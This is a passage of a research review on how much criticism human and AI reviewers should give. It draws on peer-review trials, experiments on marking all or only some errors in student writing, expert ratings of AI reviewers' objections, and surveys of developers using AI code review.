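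| Group, on the second paper | Major errors found (of 9) | Editors' rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.56 |
| Day of training | 2.96 | 2.72 |
| Self-study package | 3.14 | 2.85 |

Groups that found more errors also got better ratings, so these editors did not penalize thoroughness about serious faults, but they didn't reward it much either. The self-study group found 47% more major errors than the control group, but its rating rose by only 0.29 points, less than the 0.4 that the researchers had decided would matter to an editor. Some of that gain may have come from reviewers learning what editors want, which the training also covered. By the third paper, about six months after the training, its benefits were no longer apparent.

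In a rough comparison, filler raised the ratings of NeurIPS reviews about as much as finding one more major error raised those of *BMJ* reviews, although the fields, raters and questionnaires all differed. The *BMJ* self-study group found one additional major error per review, and its gain was about 0.4 standard deviations of the editors' ratings. The τ of 0.64 for filler at NeurIPS corresponds to about 0.5 standard deviations if scores follow a bell curve.

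Schroter and colleagues report that including the five minor errors in the count did not change the results of the *BMJ* trial, but they did not examine whether editors thought better or worse of a review for mentioning them.

Reviewers in all these experiments missed most of the flaws the researchers had planted. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), reviewers at the *BMJ* found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, before any training, and did little better on the other two papers. In *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers* (1998), Godlee and colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that a journal had already accepted. The 221 reviewers who sent back reports commented on an average of two. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports made no difference to how many weaknesses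 they found. In *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, 68% of reviewers did not realize that a fictitious paper's results failed to support its conclusions.

People who miss two thirds of the serious flaws in a paper will struggle to notice which flaws another review leaves out. This may be why raters at NeurIPS gave padded reviews so much credit for coverage. They had no list of the faults to check against, so they had to judge completeness from how the review looked. Judging completeness is much easier with such a list. In the *BMJ* trial, agreement between the two people counting planted errors was 0.91, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.65 between the two editors rating quality.

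Reviewers who reported few errors may have had the skill to find more. Schroter and colleagues suggest that some may have stopped looking once they had enough to condemn the paper. Those reviewers would not have seen the remaining errors, so they could not have chosen to withhold them. But early stopping can't be the main explanation, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection found even fewer errors. For example, more than 60% of reviewers who recommended rejection reported that the paper's randomization was biased, compared with less than 40% of the others.

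### AI feedback to reviewers at ICLR 2025

In the largest experiment with peer reviews, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) built an AI system to help reviewers improve their reviews and tested it at ICLR 2025, another large machine-learning conference. They randomly assigned 22,467 reviews to receive feedback and 22,364 to a control group. About an hour after submitting a review, a reviewer in the feedback group would get private suggestions, usually three or four, and could revise the review or ignore them.

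The system prompted reviewers to make vague comments specific and rephrase unprofessional remarks, and it pointed them to passages that might already answer their questions. The vast majority of its suggestions concerned vagueness. Thakkar and colleagues designed it not to propose new ideas, so it mostly affected how much reviewers said about each objection. As in the NeurIPS trial, reviews got longer without necessarily raising more objections, but here the extra text was meant to be useful.

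One reviewer complained that a paper on visual memory covered only image classification. The system suggested asking how the method might be adapted to tasks such as object detection and what challenges would arise, and the reviewer added both questions almost word for word. Another reviewer asked how the method performed on Llama, a family of language models. When the system pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, the reviewer asked instead for results on Llama 3 with a particular dataset. The feedback was meant to clear up a misunderstanding, but it probably created more work for the authors.

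Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Those who revised added an average of 80 words. Across everyone assigned to feedback, including those who ignored it or never received any, reviews grew by 14 words more than in the control group. The 14-word figure is the better estimate of the effect of offering feedback, because reviewers who choose to revise are probably more diligent to begin with.

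Two AI researchers then compared 100 revised reviews with their originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. This figure and the 64% for padding measure different things. The ICLR readers saw both versions side by side, while each NeurIPS rater saw only one. In a side-by-side comparison, readers could prefer the revision nearly every time even if it was only slightly better. Thakkar and colleagues also selected reviews whose writers had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions.

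Length could also explain part of the preference, since the revised reviews were generally longer and nobody compared them with originals padded to the same length. Specific questions surely help an author more than a restated heading does, but the comparison can't show how much of the 89% was due to those questions. It does suggest that detailed criticism need not put readers off when it expands on an objection the reviewer has already raised.

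Authors' rebuttals to reviews in the feedback group were 6% longer (855 words versus 807), and reviewers' replies were longer by a similar proportion. Thakkar and colleagues interpret this as greater engagement, but they did not ask authors whether they thought the extra work was worthwhile. The acceptance rate was 32.3% with feedback and 30.8% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

The reviewers in this trial received criticism of their reviews from an AI system and could choose whether to act on it. They adopted just under 18% of its 69,836 suggestions. The system nearly tripled the share of reviewers who revised their reviews, an effect that the adoption rate alone does not show. Among reviewers who revised, those who received fewer suggestions tended to adopt a larger share of them. This may be because a short list is easier to work through. But the system also wrote more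 suggestions for reviews with more problems, and the people who wrote those reviews may have been less willing to fix them.

Thakkar and colleagues assumed from the start that reviewers would dislike tedious feedback. One of the five language models in their system removed superficial or nitpicky suggestions so as not to "overwhelm or annoy reviewers". All the feedback that reviewers received had been filtered this way, so the trial can't show whether the discarded suggestions would have annoyed anyone, or how many would have improved a review.

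## Controlled experiments on marking all errors or a few in writing

Teachers have long disagreed about whether to mark every error in a student's essay or only some, so researchers in language teaching have tested the question several times. Their results bear directly on selectivity because the experiments gave some students a long list of true objections and others a short one, which none of the peer-review trials did. False alarms also matter less here than in code review, since people seldom dispute that a sentence lacks an article.

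### Comprehensive and focused correction

Comprehensive correction, which some researchers call unfocused, marks all the errors in a text or a wide range of them. Focused correction marks one or a few types of error and leaves the others alone. Suppose a student of English writes:

> Our shop open last year in small street near station. Many customer hear about us on the radio, but advertisement was too expensive, we stopped it in March.

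A teacher who corrects comprehensively makes seven changes:

> Our shop open**ed** last year in **a** small street near **the** station. Many customer**s** hear**d** about us on the radio, but **the** advertisement was too expensive, **so** we stopped it in March.

A teacher who focuses on articles makes three:

> Our shop open last year in **a** small street near **the** station. Many customer hear about us on the radio, but **the** advertisement was too expensive, we stopped it in March.

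The focused version has perfect precision but only 43% recall, although the teacher surely noticed the other four errors. A student who doesn't know the teacher is marking only articles could conclude that "Many customer hear about us" is good English.

Both versions above use direct correction, in which the teacher writes the correct form. In indirect correction, the teacher only marks where the error is, often with a code for its type, and the student has to fix it.

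Researchers draw the line between focused and comprehensive correction in different places. In *Is Less Really More?*, a defense of comprehensive correction, Falhasiri (2021) notes that researchers have used "unfocused" for correcting as few as three types of error and as many as 20. An error type can also be narrow, such as the definite article, or broad, such as everything that can stand before a noun.

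Teachers who mark only some errors choose them by type, whereas a code reviewer who wants to avoid overwhelming the author would normally choose by severity. The nearest equivalent in code review would be commenting only on file access problems, serious or not. Some experimenters picked types of error that were especially common or harmful, but none marked only the worst errors in each essay.

### Effects on accuracy

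*Evidence on the effectiveness of comprehensive error correction in second language writing* (Van Beuningen, De Jong and Kuiken, 2012) tested whether marking every error helps students or just overwhelms them. In the study, 268 pupils at Dutch secondary schools, most of them from Moroccan, Turkish or Surinamese backgrounds, wrote a text about biology. A week later, one group revised it with every error corrected, a second revised it with every error marked by a code, a third revised it without help, and a fourth wrote a new text instead. All four groups wrote further texts one week and four weeks after that.

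The two groups that received corrections wrote more accurately than the other two, both when revising and in the new texts. Only direct correction improved grammar in new writing, while codes helped most with other errors, such as poor word choice. The corrected pupils did not switch to simpler sentences or a narrower vocabulary, contrary to what some opponents of grammar correction had predicted.

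Comprehensive correction can therefore work, but the trial had no focused group, so it can't show whether marking fewer errors would have worked better. Van Beuningen, De Jong and colleagues (2019) later summarized the trial in *The effectiveness of comprehensive corrective feedback in improving L2 written accuracy* and also cautioned that these pupils heard Dutch all day. Students who encounter a language only in class may respond differently.

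At least five experiments have compared the two policies directly, all with students of English. Ellis and colleagues ran one in Japan in 2008, and Sheen, Wright and Moldawa ran one in the United States in 2009. Three more followed:

- Frear and Chiu (2015), in *The effect of focused and unfocused indirect written corrective feedback*, worked with students in Taiwan.
- Rahimi (2021), in *A comparative study of the impact of focused vs. comprehensive corrective feedback*, worked with French speakers in Canada.
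- Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Coded Focused and Unfocused Corrective Feedback on ESL Student Writing Accuracy*, worked with students in Hong Kong.

| Experiment | Students and length | Errors marked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellis and colleagues | 49, ten weeks | Articles, or many types | Both groups beat students without correction; no significant difference between them |
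| Sheen and colleagues | 80, nine weeks | Articles, or five types | Focused group better on articles |
| Frear and Chiu | 42, three weeks | Regular verbs, or many types | Both groups beat students without correction; no difference between them |
| Rahimi | 78 | Two types, or five | Focused group better on the two types; comprehensive group more accurate overall |
| Deng and colleagues | 47, four weeks | Three types, or fifteen | Focused group better when revising; little difference in new writing |

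These experiments each had 42 to 80 students split into three or four groups, so they could easily miss a modest difference. The two null results therefore don't show that the policies are equally good. In the experiment by Sheen and colleagues, the comprehensive group did no better than students who hadn't done the writing tasks. However, Falhasiri notes that other researchers criticized the methods of both early studies.

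Rahimi's result suggests that the argument has been so hard to settle because either marking all errors or marking a few can look better, depending on which errors the researcher counts. Students whose teacher marked only two types of error improved more on those two, but students who received comprehensive correction made significantly fewer errors in four of the five types marked, and their essays ended up more accurate overall.

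For example, suppose an essay typically contains 20 errors, of which 6 involve articles. If focused correction halves the article errors in the next essay and changes nothing else, it removes 3 errors. If comprehensive correction removes a third of the article errors and a fifth of the other 14, it removes 2 + 2.8 = 4.8. Focused correction is then better only if an article error does more than 2.8 times as much harm as each of the others. A teacher would find it hard to justify that ratio for articles, but it is modest for serious bugs, given DoorDash's eight-to-one weighting. The case for a short list is therefore stronger when the critic can select errors by severity.

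### Do extra marks crowd out the others?

The Hong Kong trial is the closest test of whether extra corrections stop people from acting on the rest. Deng and colleagues assigned three existing classes to different kinds of marking. A class of 15 received codes for errors in articles, singular and plural nouns, and verb forms. A class of 18 received codes for those three types and twelve more, including prepositions, word choice and run-on sentences. The third class, of 14, received no marks on grammar. All three classes received comments on content and organization, and the two that received codes also got a sheet explaining them.

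In the first revision, the focused class made significantly fewer errors than either of the others. The comprehensive class did not differ significantly from the class without grammar marks on any of the three error types, in any text the researchers analyzed.

Both classes with marked grammar received codes for article errors, but the comprehensive class did worse on articles when revising. Marking twelve additional error types apparently led these students to miss some corrections they would otherwise have made. A code review that lists one serious bug among six remarks on style would harm a developer in the same way.

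Tang (a pseudonym), one of the students interviewed, had weak English. She fixed the errors in her first two paragraphs and left most of the rest. She said she had tried to look up every code but gave up "because there were too many errors in my draft". She also found the explanations of the codes hard to read, so clearer comments might have helped her correct more errors, even if there were just as many comments.

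This evidence is suggestive but weak. The analysis of the first revision covered only 38 students, and because Deng and colleagues assigned whole classes, some of the gap could come from differences between the classes. The advantage also faded. In the next new text, the focused class did better than the comprehensive class only on articles, and by the final exam no difference was statistically significant after adjustment for the number of comparisons. In new writing, the focused class never did significantly better than the class without grammar marks.

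Frear and Chiu's trial suggests the opposite. According to Falhasiri, their comprehensive group noticed and used corrections as well as the focused group did, despite receiving many more. The Dutch pupils also managed to revise with every error marked. Weak students working from codes may be the most easily overwhelmed, which would fit what reviewers have found when pooling studies.

### Pooled results

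Kang and Han (2015) combined just over 20 studies that compared students who received corrections with students who didn't. According to ELT Research Bites' summary for teachers, *Written Feedback*, correction had a small to moderate benefit. Focused correction had a much larger average effect than comprehensive correction, but the difference was not statistically significant. Students' proficiency mattered more. Students with better English gained more from correction, and the effect for beginners was negative, though only one study tested beginners.

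Comparing averages across studies probably overstates the benefit of focused correction. Researchers who correct only errors with "a" and "the" usually measure only those errors, while researchers who correct everything measure overall accuracy, which should be harder to improve in a few weeks. Direct comparisons avoid this problem when they score both groups on the same errors, and their results are less one-sided.

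Pooled analyses of error correction have reached conclusions ranging from strong support to the view that it is useless and perhaps harmful. Truscott, a longtime opponent of grammar correction, argues in *The effectiveness of error correction* that the favorable conclusions depend on vague ideas of effectiveness that have little to do with what teachers want to achieve. Mao, Lee and Li (2024), in *Written corrective feedback in second language writing*, consider the evidence on how many errors to mark inconclusive and say that most of the experiments are little like real classrooms.

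### The argument that less is more

Icy Lee, a specialist in second-language writing who co-wrote that review, had earlier recommended focused correction over comprehensive correction. In *Teacher written corrective feedback: Less is more* (Lee, 2019), she contends that teachers spend a massive amount of time on comprehensive correction and that it causes problems for them and their students.

Two replies from practicing teachers accepted part of Lee's argument. Li and Han (2020), in *Practitioners respond to Icy Lee's 'Teacher written corrective feedback'*, also opposed unthinking comprehensive correction but questioned whether less is more. McLellan (2020), in a reply with the same title, called Lee's opinions valid in many respects but too poorly substantiated to change what teachers do. Falhasiri wrote a longer rebuttal that addresses Lee's arguments one at a time.

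Part of the dispute is about how people learn languages. Lee argues that corrections too far beyond a student's current stage are wasted because the student can't absorb them. Falhasiri replies that the theory behind this claim describes fluent speech. A writer has time to recall a rule and apply it deliberately, even if they would still get it wrong in conversation. Neither argument applies easily to a developer who knows the programming language but overlooked a bug.

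The argument about attention transfers better. Lee and others argue that people can process only so much, so a student who receives dozens of corrections will take in fewer of them. Falhasiri answers that many corrections take little effort to process because they remind students of rules they already half know. By the same reasoning, six remarks about missing docstrings should tire a developer less than six unfamiliar bugs, although each docstring still takes time to write. Falhasiri concedes that this may not hold for less proficient students and that researchers need to test them.

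Lee also says that pages covered in red ink discourage students. In interview studies, some students did feel disheartened when a teacher crossed out almost every word. But Falhasiri points out that those studies did not compare comprehensive correction with focused correction, and that the students also complained of vague comments and unfamiliar codes. In one of the studies, by Mahfoodh (2017), students disliked the corrections but still used them successfully. A low rating for a long critique may therefore be weak evidence of whether it helped.

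The teacher's workload is a strong reason to mark less, but it hardly applies to an AI critic, which can write a hundred comments with almost as little effort as ten. The reader's time and attention are still limited. To save both, Falhasiri suggests that students first run a grammar checker and ask classmates for corrections, which removes most of the spelling and punctuation errors before the teacher sees the draft. They can then tally the remaining errors by type, which reduces a long list to a few patterns. Similarly, a developer could run an automatic style checker before requesting a review, and an AI reviewer could group ten identical complaints into one, both of which would shorten the list without hiding any errors.

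Falhasiri advises teachers to mark a fairly large or very large number of error types, depending on the class. He does not claim to have shown that comprehensive correction teaches more, and he calls for further research on whether students retain more from it.

### What students ask for

Language students mostly prefer or expect teachers to mark every error, according to studies cited by Falhasiri (Leki, 1991; Ferris and Roberts, 2001; Lee, 2008; McMartin-Miller, 2014). Without correction, some students feel anxious and lose confidence in their teacher. People who receive criticism therefore don't always want less of it.

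Students may want more corrections than a developer waiting to merge a change does, because they are there to learn, partly from being corrected. They also can't easily tell which errors a teacher has skipped, so only full marking assures them that the unmarked sentences are right. Developers who rely on a reviewer to find bugs they can't see have the same reason to want every error marked, but a deadline gives them a stronger reason to want fewer comments.

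Students can also want more correction than helps them, which is the opposite of the problem that worries developers of AI critics. In Hong Kong, comprehensive marking did not measurably help a class with weak English. If students like these rated an AI writing tutor according to the preferences they express in surveys, training on their ratings would push the tutor to mark more errors than they could use.

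Students' ratings might not follow their stated preferences. A student can sincerely favor full correction in a survey yet feel crushed by an essay that comes back with 60 marks. Falhasiri calls for studies that compare students' reactions to the two kinds of correction. For training an AI critic, reactions to actual marked essays would be much more informative than survey answers, since a thumbs-up or thumbs-down records a reaction.

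### Which corrections writers carry out

A writer can act on a comment without understanding it. Students in the Hong Kong trial could fix articles and plurals almost mechanically once a code had shown them where to look. Verb forms were harder because the code didn't show how to correct them. For example, one student wrote "nearly half of the teachers choose i-class" in a sentence that already had a main verb, and the code for "verb form" doesn't show that the sentence needs "choosing". In the first revision, focused marking produced a significant gain on the other two types of error but not on verb forms. Apart from the number of comments, the difficulty of the error and the amount of explanation therefore seem to affect which corrections writers make.

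Studies that follow individual students have found similar results. Deng and colleagues describe research by Han and Hyland (2015) on four learners at a Chinese university, who sometimes ignored corrections or even mistook them for praise. They could use dictionaries and other resources to fix errors when they didn't clearly understand the rules involved. Their goals and beliefs about correction strongly affected how well their strategies worked. In Australia, Storch and Wigglesworth (2010) found that students engaged more with indirect than direct correction, but could take in corrections of superficial errors, such as punctuation, with little or no visible effort.

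These findings suggest caution in judging comments by whether people act on them, as developers of code-review tools do with the resolution rate. The rate will tend to favor comments that are easy to carry out. A busy writer can add a missing article in a second but may postpone fixing a muddled argument, which may need a new paragraph. A critic tuned on the rate could then learn to drop difficult objections as well as tedious ones.

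The rate can also count a failed correction as a success. Li, another student in the Hong Kong trial, had written "But it just 17% of customers" as a separate sentence, and her teacher marked it as a fragment. The sample correction on her sheet joined two sentences, so she replaced the full stop before "But" with a comma. Her revision responded to the comment, but the clause still had no verb.

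## What experts and developers say in ratings and surveys

Most raters in the experiments so far judged whole critiques. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) instead asked experts to judge each objection separately. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours marking 2,960 objections to 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Each scientist handled papers in their own subfield. Some objections came from the journals' own reviewers and the rest from three AI models from late 2025.

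### Three scales for one objection

The scientists answered up to three questions about each objection.

1. **Correctness:** Does the problem really exist in the paper, and does the reviewer state it clearly?
2. **Significance:** If the objection is correct, would addressing it meaningfully improve the paper (2 points), is it marginal, like a typo (1 point), or should the reviewer have left it out (0 points)?
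3. **Evidence:** If the objection is correct and at least marginally significant, does the reviewer support it well enough?

A correct objection that scores 0 for significance is a nitpick. For 27 papers, a second scientist rated the same objections. The two scientists agreed 86% of the time on correctness and 88% on evidence, but only 60% on significance. Significance has three levels, which leaves more room to disagree, but the gap remains after correcting for chance (0.44 for significance and 0.82 for correctness, where 1 is perfect agreement). A critic that learns to drop minor objections therefore learns from the judgment on which specialists agree least.

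The scientists also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Full marks on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

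The AI reviewers made more false objections than the best human reviewer, but their correct objections mattered more. GPT-5.2's lead in the last column is statistically significant, while the other two models score about the same as the best human.

Kim and colleagues told the AI reviewers to raise at most five objections. The models raised 4.2 on average, and the human reviewers raised 8.8. Kim and colleagues call the limit a stricter bar for the AI, and they average the marks within each paper to account for the difference in numbers. But a limit can also raise a critic's average mark, because a critic who stops after their five best points leaves out the weaker ones.

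Counting the objections that earned full marks reverses the result. The best human reviewers made 544 of them, or about 5.0 per review, and GPT-5.2 made 259, or about 2.4 per review. The human reviews also contained far more objections that fell short (595 against 183). An author should prefer the best human review to get as many important, well-supported criticisms as possible, and GPT-5.2's to waste as little time as possible.

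### What changes when raters judge objections singly

A scientist who rates objections one at a time has no reason to rate one lower because it appears alongside eight others. A nitpick still gets a low rating, but it can't lower the rating of a serious objection beside it. This removes the penalty for a long list, including any part of it that is justified, since the ratings don't account for the time an author needs to get through the whole list.

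A developer who trains a critic on such marks must decide how to combine them. Suppose only the comment about `/safedir_private` in the file-function example earns full marks. Averaging then gives the one-comment review 100% and the seven-comment review 14%. Counting the comments with full marks gives each review 1, and counting correct comments gives the shorter review 1 and the longer one 7. When raters give a whole critique a single score, they make this choice themselves, and the developer can't see how they made it.

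When the scientists chose the best and worst human reviewer, they were judging whole reviews, and they did not favor short lists. Kim and colleagues report marks for 1,139 objections from the best reviewers and 833 from the worst. Almost the same number fell short of full marks (595 and 589), so the best reviews were longer because they contained more good objections. These experts evidently didn't mind a long list if the additions were worthwhile. Their choice is little evidence of how they would judge additions that are true but trivial, and they had just marked every objection, so they probably gave the content more attention than most raters would.

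A further test shows that a limit on objections can lead a model to leave out valid ones. Kim and colleagues ran a later model, GPT-5.4, on 78 of the papers, using an AI judge that agrees with the scientists about as often as they agree with each other. They measured recall against the human objections that two annotators had given full marks. When they raised the limit from five objections to fifteen, the average number of objections rose from 3.6 to 7.4 and recall rose from 27% to 42%. The judge considered about the same share of objections fully satisfactory under both limits (94% and 95%).

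Under the lower limit, the model omitted objections as good as the ones it made, even though it usually had room for at least one more. The scores can't show whether it noticed those problems and withheld them, or found them only because it looked harder under the higher limit. Longer lists don't guarantee better coverage. OpenAIReview, another AI reviewing tool, raised 18.6 objections per paper but had a recall of only 41%, and the judge was satisfied with only 58% of its objections.

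### Points that only the AI raised

About 26% of the AI reviewers' objections did not appear in any human review of the same paper. Of these, 82% were correct and 48% earned full marks, slightly below the 55% that earned full marks among objections a human had also raised. About one AI objection in eight was both new and earned full marks, or roughly one for every two AI reviews. These figures are approximate, because Kim and colleagues used a language model to match the objections, and the 26% could plausibly be from 16% to 35%.

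Some of the new points came from work that people find tedious. One paper introduced a formula for the quantum state of a solid. GPT-5.2 compared the formula in the text with the algorithm and the submitted code, and found that a reader could not tell which version the researchers had run. No other reviewer had checked. The scientist who marked the objection was impressed and admitted that they don't regularly read code because "it would consume a substantial amount of time".

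Together, the three AI reviewers raised only 59% of the human objections that had earned full marks. Human reviewers overlap even less with one another, as a second human raised only about 26% of the first one's points.

### Minor issues presented as serious

The scientists could also write comments, and 260 of these described a weakness of the AI reviewers. The most common complaint, made in 54 comments, was that the AI lacked knowledge of a field's norms. In another 46, scientists called its demands too harsh or outside the paper's scope. For example, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for omitting details that outsiders would need to reproduce its analysis. The scientist agreed that the details were missing but called the objection irrelevant, because researchers at CERN keep such material within the collaboration.

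Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers inflate minor issues, but raters marked the AI's correct objections as more significant than those of the best human. Both can be true if the AI raises fewer minor issues but describes them as major. The comments don't measure how often this happens, because they were optional and people tend to comment on what annoys them. If exaggeration is the problem, the remedy is for the critic to label severity more accurately, which it can do without dropping any objections.

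### Votes for concise reviews

Evaluators who compared whole AI reviews side by side reportedly preferred the concise ones. *OmniScientist* (2025) describes a set of AI research tools and a website, ScienceArena, that ranks such tools by votes. A user submits a request, sees two anonymous answers and picks one. The developers invited doctoral students and faculty to vote. The site turns the votes into ratings with essentially the same formula that reward models use, so a company could train a critic on this kind of data.

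According to the developers, voters liked paper reviews that concentrated on the main strengths and weaknesses and mentioned secondary issues briefly. They disliked reviews that covered everything from the methods to the typos, because the many minor comments hid the main judgment and made the review seem machine-written. In the developers' example, the longer review was 7,256 words, more than four times the length of the shorter one.

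This is the most direct report of the preference for selective criticism, but the evidence is thin. The developers do not say how many people voted on reviews, how many votes they cast or how large the preference was. They did not control for length, and different systems wrote the reviews, so the concise ones may have been better in other ways. The votes also cannot distinguish a preference for brevity from a preference for selectivity. A review of 7,256 words could lose because it makes too many points, takes too long over each one, or never reaches a verdict.

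When voters on the same site compared summaries of research literature, they rewarded apparent thoroughness, favoring summaries with more citations even if the text barely discussed them. The developers consider this a bias. The preference suggests that voters had no general dislike of long lists, and that they expected a critic in particular to decide what matters.

The result may be consistent with the trial in which padding NeurIPS reviews raised their ratings, because even the padded reviews were about a tenth as long as the review in the ScienceArena example. Raters may reward length up to a point and then lose patience.

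### Very short and very long conference reviews

*Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked at both extremes in real reviews. It used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to score from 1 to 5 how well each review explained its reasoning. The model did not have access to the papers under review, so its scores do not measure whether an objection was true or whether the reviewer had missed something.

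Chen and colleagues sampled 1,155 human reviews from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2025. The shortest tenth, with at most 495 characters each, averaged 2.66, compared with 2.88 for the rest. A model classed 34% of these very short reviews as mostly impressions rather than analysis, a modest difference from 24% of the others. It found none of the reasoning faults it looked for in 16% of the very short reviews. Chen and colleagues point out that some papers don't need a long review.

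Only nine of the ICLR 2025 reviews searched had 30 or more numbered items in a repetitive, template-like style. Two reviewers each listed 40 weaknesses and then 40 questions that largely repeated them. One complained that a paper did not report standard deviations or compare its method with a particular alternative. The other wanted the speed on different hardware and the performance in several languages. The AI judge classed both reviews as impressions, despite their specific requests. Many of the 80 weaknesses may be true, but the lists don't show an author which ones matter. Such reviews are too rare to explain much of people's irritation with human reviewers, though an AI critic could easily produce many of them.

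Chen and colleagues also ran a small test with length held constant. For each of 35 papers, a model wrote two reviews of about 250 words, one focused on a substantial concern and the other on peripheral requests. The AI judge scored the substantial one higher in 33 cases. This suggests that an AI rater can score substantial criticism higher when length is equal, although models from the same family wrote and judged the reviews. Without such a control, AI-written reviews scored 0.65 points higher than human ones, and differences in length and venue accounted for 74% of that gap.

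### Longer reviews and later citations

Ratings show what people think of a review, but a review they dislike might still improve the paper. In *On the peer review reports*, Maddi and Miotti (2023) therefore compared review length with the number of citations the published papers later received. They used data from Publons, a website where researchers record their reviewing, and adjusted for the journal's impact, the field, the year, funding, open access and international collaboration.

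Maddi and Miotti found that longer reviews went with more citations in eight of their nine statistical models, though two of those results are significant only at the lenient 10% level. In the four models that use plain citation counts, a review twice as long goes with 3% to 19% more citations, so the estimate depends heavily on the model. The researchers also excluded reviews under 200 words, more than a third of the total, after finding no relationship between length and citations among them.

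The main problem is selection. Reviewers chose which reviews to add to Publons, and they may have added the ones they were proud of. The papers are also unusual in that about 43% are open access and 74% have funding, compared with 29% and 54% in the wider literature. Maddi and Miotti could reweight the sample to match those shares, but they could not correct for reviewers' reasons for taking part. All the papers had been accepted, so the data leave out any review that contributed to a paper's rejection.

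Even without these problems, the longer reviews may not have caused the citations. A promising paper may attract a more careful reviewer, who writes more, and the paper would have gathered citations anyway. The data also include only word counts, so they can't show whether the useful reviews made more objections or explained each one better. They are weak evidence that long reviews help, and they don't show that authors would be better off without them.

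### Developers' complaints about AI comments

For code review, the largest survey is in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Its 2,590 respondents, about 9% of those invited, all worked at one large software company and answered in July and August 2026. The researchers asked how often they ran into various problems with AI review comments.

| Problem with AI comments | Developers who met it at least half the time |
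|---|---|
| Missed some important issues | 54% |
| Too wordy or complex | 53% |
| Nitpicking | 42% |
| Too many comments | 39% |
| Inaccurate | 35% |
| Duplicates | 16% |

Incompleteness and wordiness tied as the most common complaints, so these developers don't simply want less criticism. More of them complained about wordy comments than about numerous ones, which suggests they want brevity more than selectivity. But the question about wordiness also mentioned complexity, and a short comment can be complex. The answers also don't show how many of the nitpicks were true.

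Only 11% of the developers surveyed had scaled back AI review because of negative feedback, or had seen someone do so. By comparison, 55% had run several AI passes or AI reviewers on the same change, or had seen this done. Several developers may have been describing the same team, so the survey doesn't measure how many teams cut back.

The researchers also asked which strategies had helped most and estimated the chance that a developer would rank each one first. The chance was 20% for multiple passes, 2% for scaling back, and 1% for telling the AI to change the length, tone or format of its comments. Developers who had tried these strategies apparently found it more helpful to have the reviewer catch more problems than to have it say less.

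When using AI for review, 46% of reviewers had it draft comments and then posted only some of them, while 23% let it post automatically. One interviewee had let an AI reviewer post by itself until colleagues complained that it was "way too verbose". He now runs it privately and sifts through the results, so he decides what to leave out and can still look at it.

People also withhold some of their own objections. When asked how they cope with the volume of AI-written code, 38% of respondents said they avoid commenting on less important issues. A human review that a company uses as a model for its AI critic may therefore omit faults that the reviewer saw.

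Some interviewees also felt freer to nitpick because the code's author would often pass the comments to an AI agent. In the survey, 31% said that authors now take criticism less personally, and 12% disagreed. If an agent can fix a missing docstring in seconds, pointing it out makes much less work for the author, so ratings from before such agents were common may understate how well developers now tolerate minor comments.

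### What practitioners argue in public

For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,837 Reddit threads and 1,263 web articles rather than surveying 3,100 people. They used a language model to label the claims in these sources, then worked out by hand how practitioners think the parts of code review affect one another.

Writers disagree about how automated review affects code quality and security. Some say it catches real defects, and according to one article, CodeRabbit found about 82% of planted bugs. Others say it catches style issues but misses serious problems, such as bugs that appear only under heavy load. Critics also warn that it raises false alarms and gives teams false confidence.

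Many practitioners want people to be selective about what they review. One writes that the goal is "to direct attention where it matters", and another claims that a few hours with the right checklist will find more than weeks of general review. Both arguments are about saving human reviewers effort, so, like the argument from teachers' workload, they hardly apply to an AI critic.

Agarwal and colleagues treat their material as argument rather than proof. It overrepresents early adopters and companies with something to sell, and AI may have written some of it. It shows which positions people hold, but not how common or correct those positions are.

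### Faults that nobody can report

Among developers, 54% said that AI comments missed important issues and 53% said that the comments were too wordy. The similar figures probably understate how much the AI leaves out, because developers can see wordiness directly but learn of a missed issue only if something reveals it, such as a colleague, a test or a crash.

The number of known misses also depends on how carefully people check the AI's work. Suppose an AI reviewer misses ten serious faults a month and human reviewers catch four of them. If the reviewers then rely more on the AI and catch only one, a survey would record fewer misses even though the AI is no better. In *Level Up!*, 46% of developers worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI, so they are poor judges of what the AI missed.

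The scientists in the *Nature* study could compare several reviews of the same paper, which an author with only one review cannot do. Kim and colleagues also asked them to note points that only one reviewer had raised. But the scientists marked only the objections that some reviewer had made, so a fault that every reviewer missed or withheld could not affect anyone's score.

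## What deployed code reviewers learned from developers' reactions

Companies that run AI code reviewers can learn from far more reactions than any survey collects, but only from reactions to comments the reviewer posted. Sellers of older bug-finding software faced the same limit. In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2010), Bessey and colleagues describe selling Coverity, a program that searches code for errors without running it, to about 700 customers. On whether missed errors matter, they write, "Of course not; they are invisible." But some customers did test for missed errors, by planting bugs before a trial or checking whether Coverity could find a bug that had recently hurt them. Customers also objected when an upgrade lost errors that the old version had reported.

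Customers could also object when an upgrade found more errors. At one company, version 2.4 of Coverity's tool had reported about 2,400 errors. The staff had fixed about 1,200 of them when version 3.6 raised the count to 3,600. The manager was furious because the upgrade seemed to undo the team's work and because the old version had missed so many errors. Some companies never upgraded, and Coverity's developers tried to keep changes in the reported errors below 5% per release.

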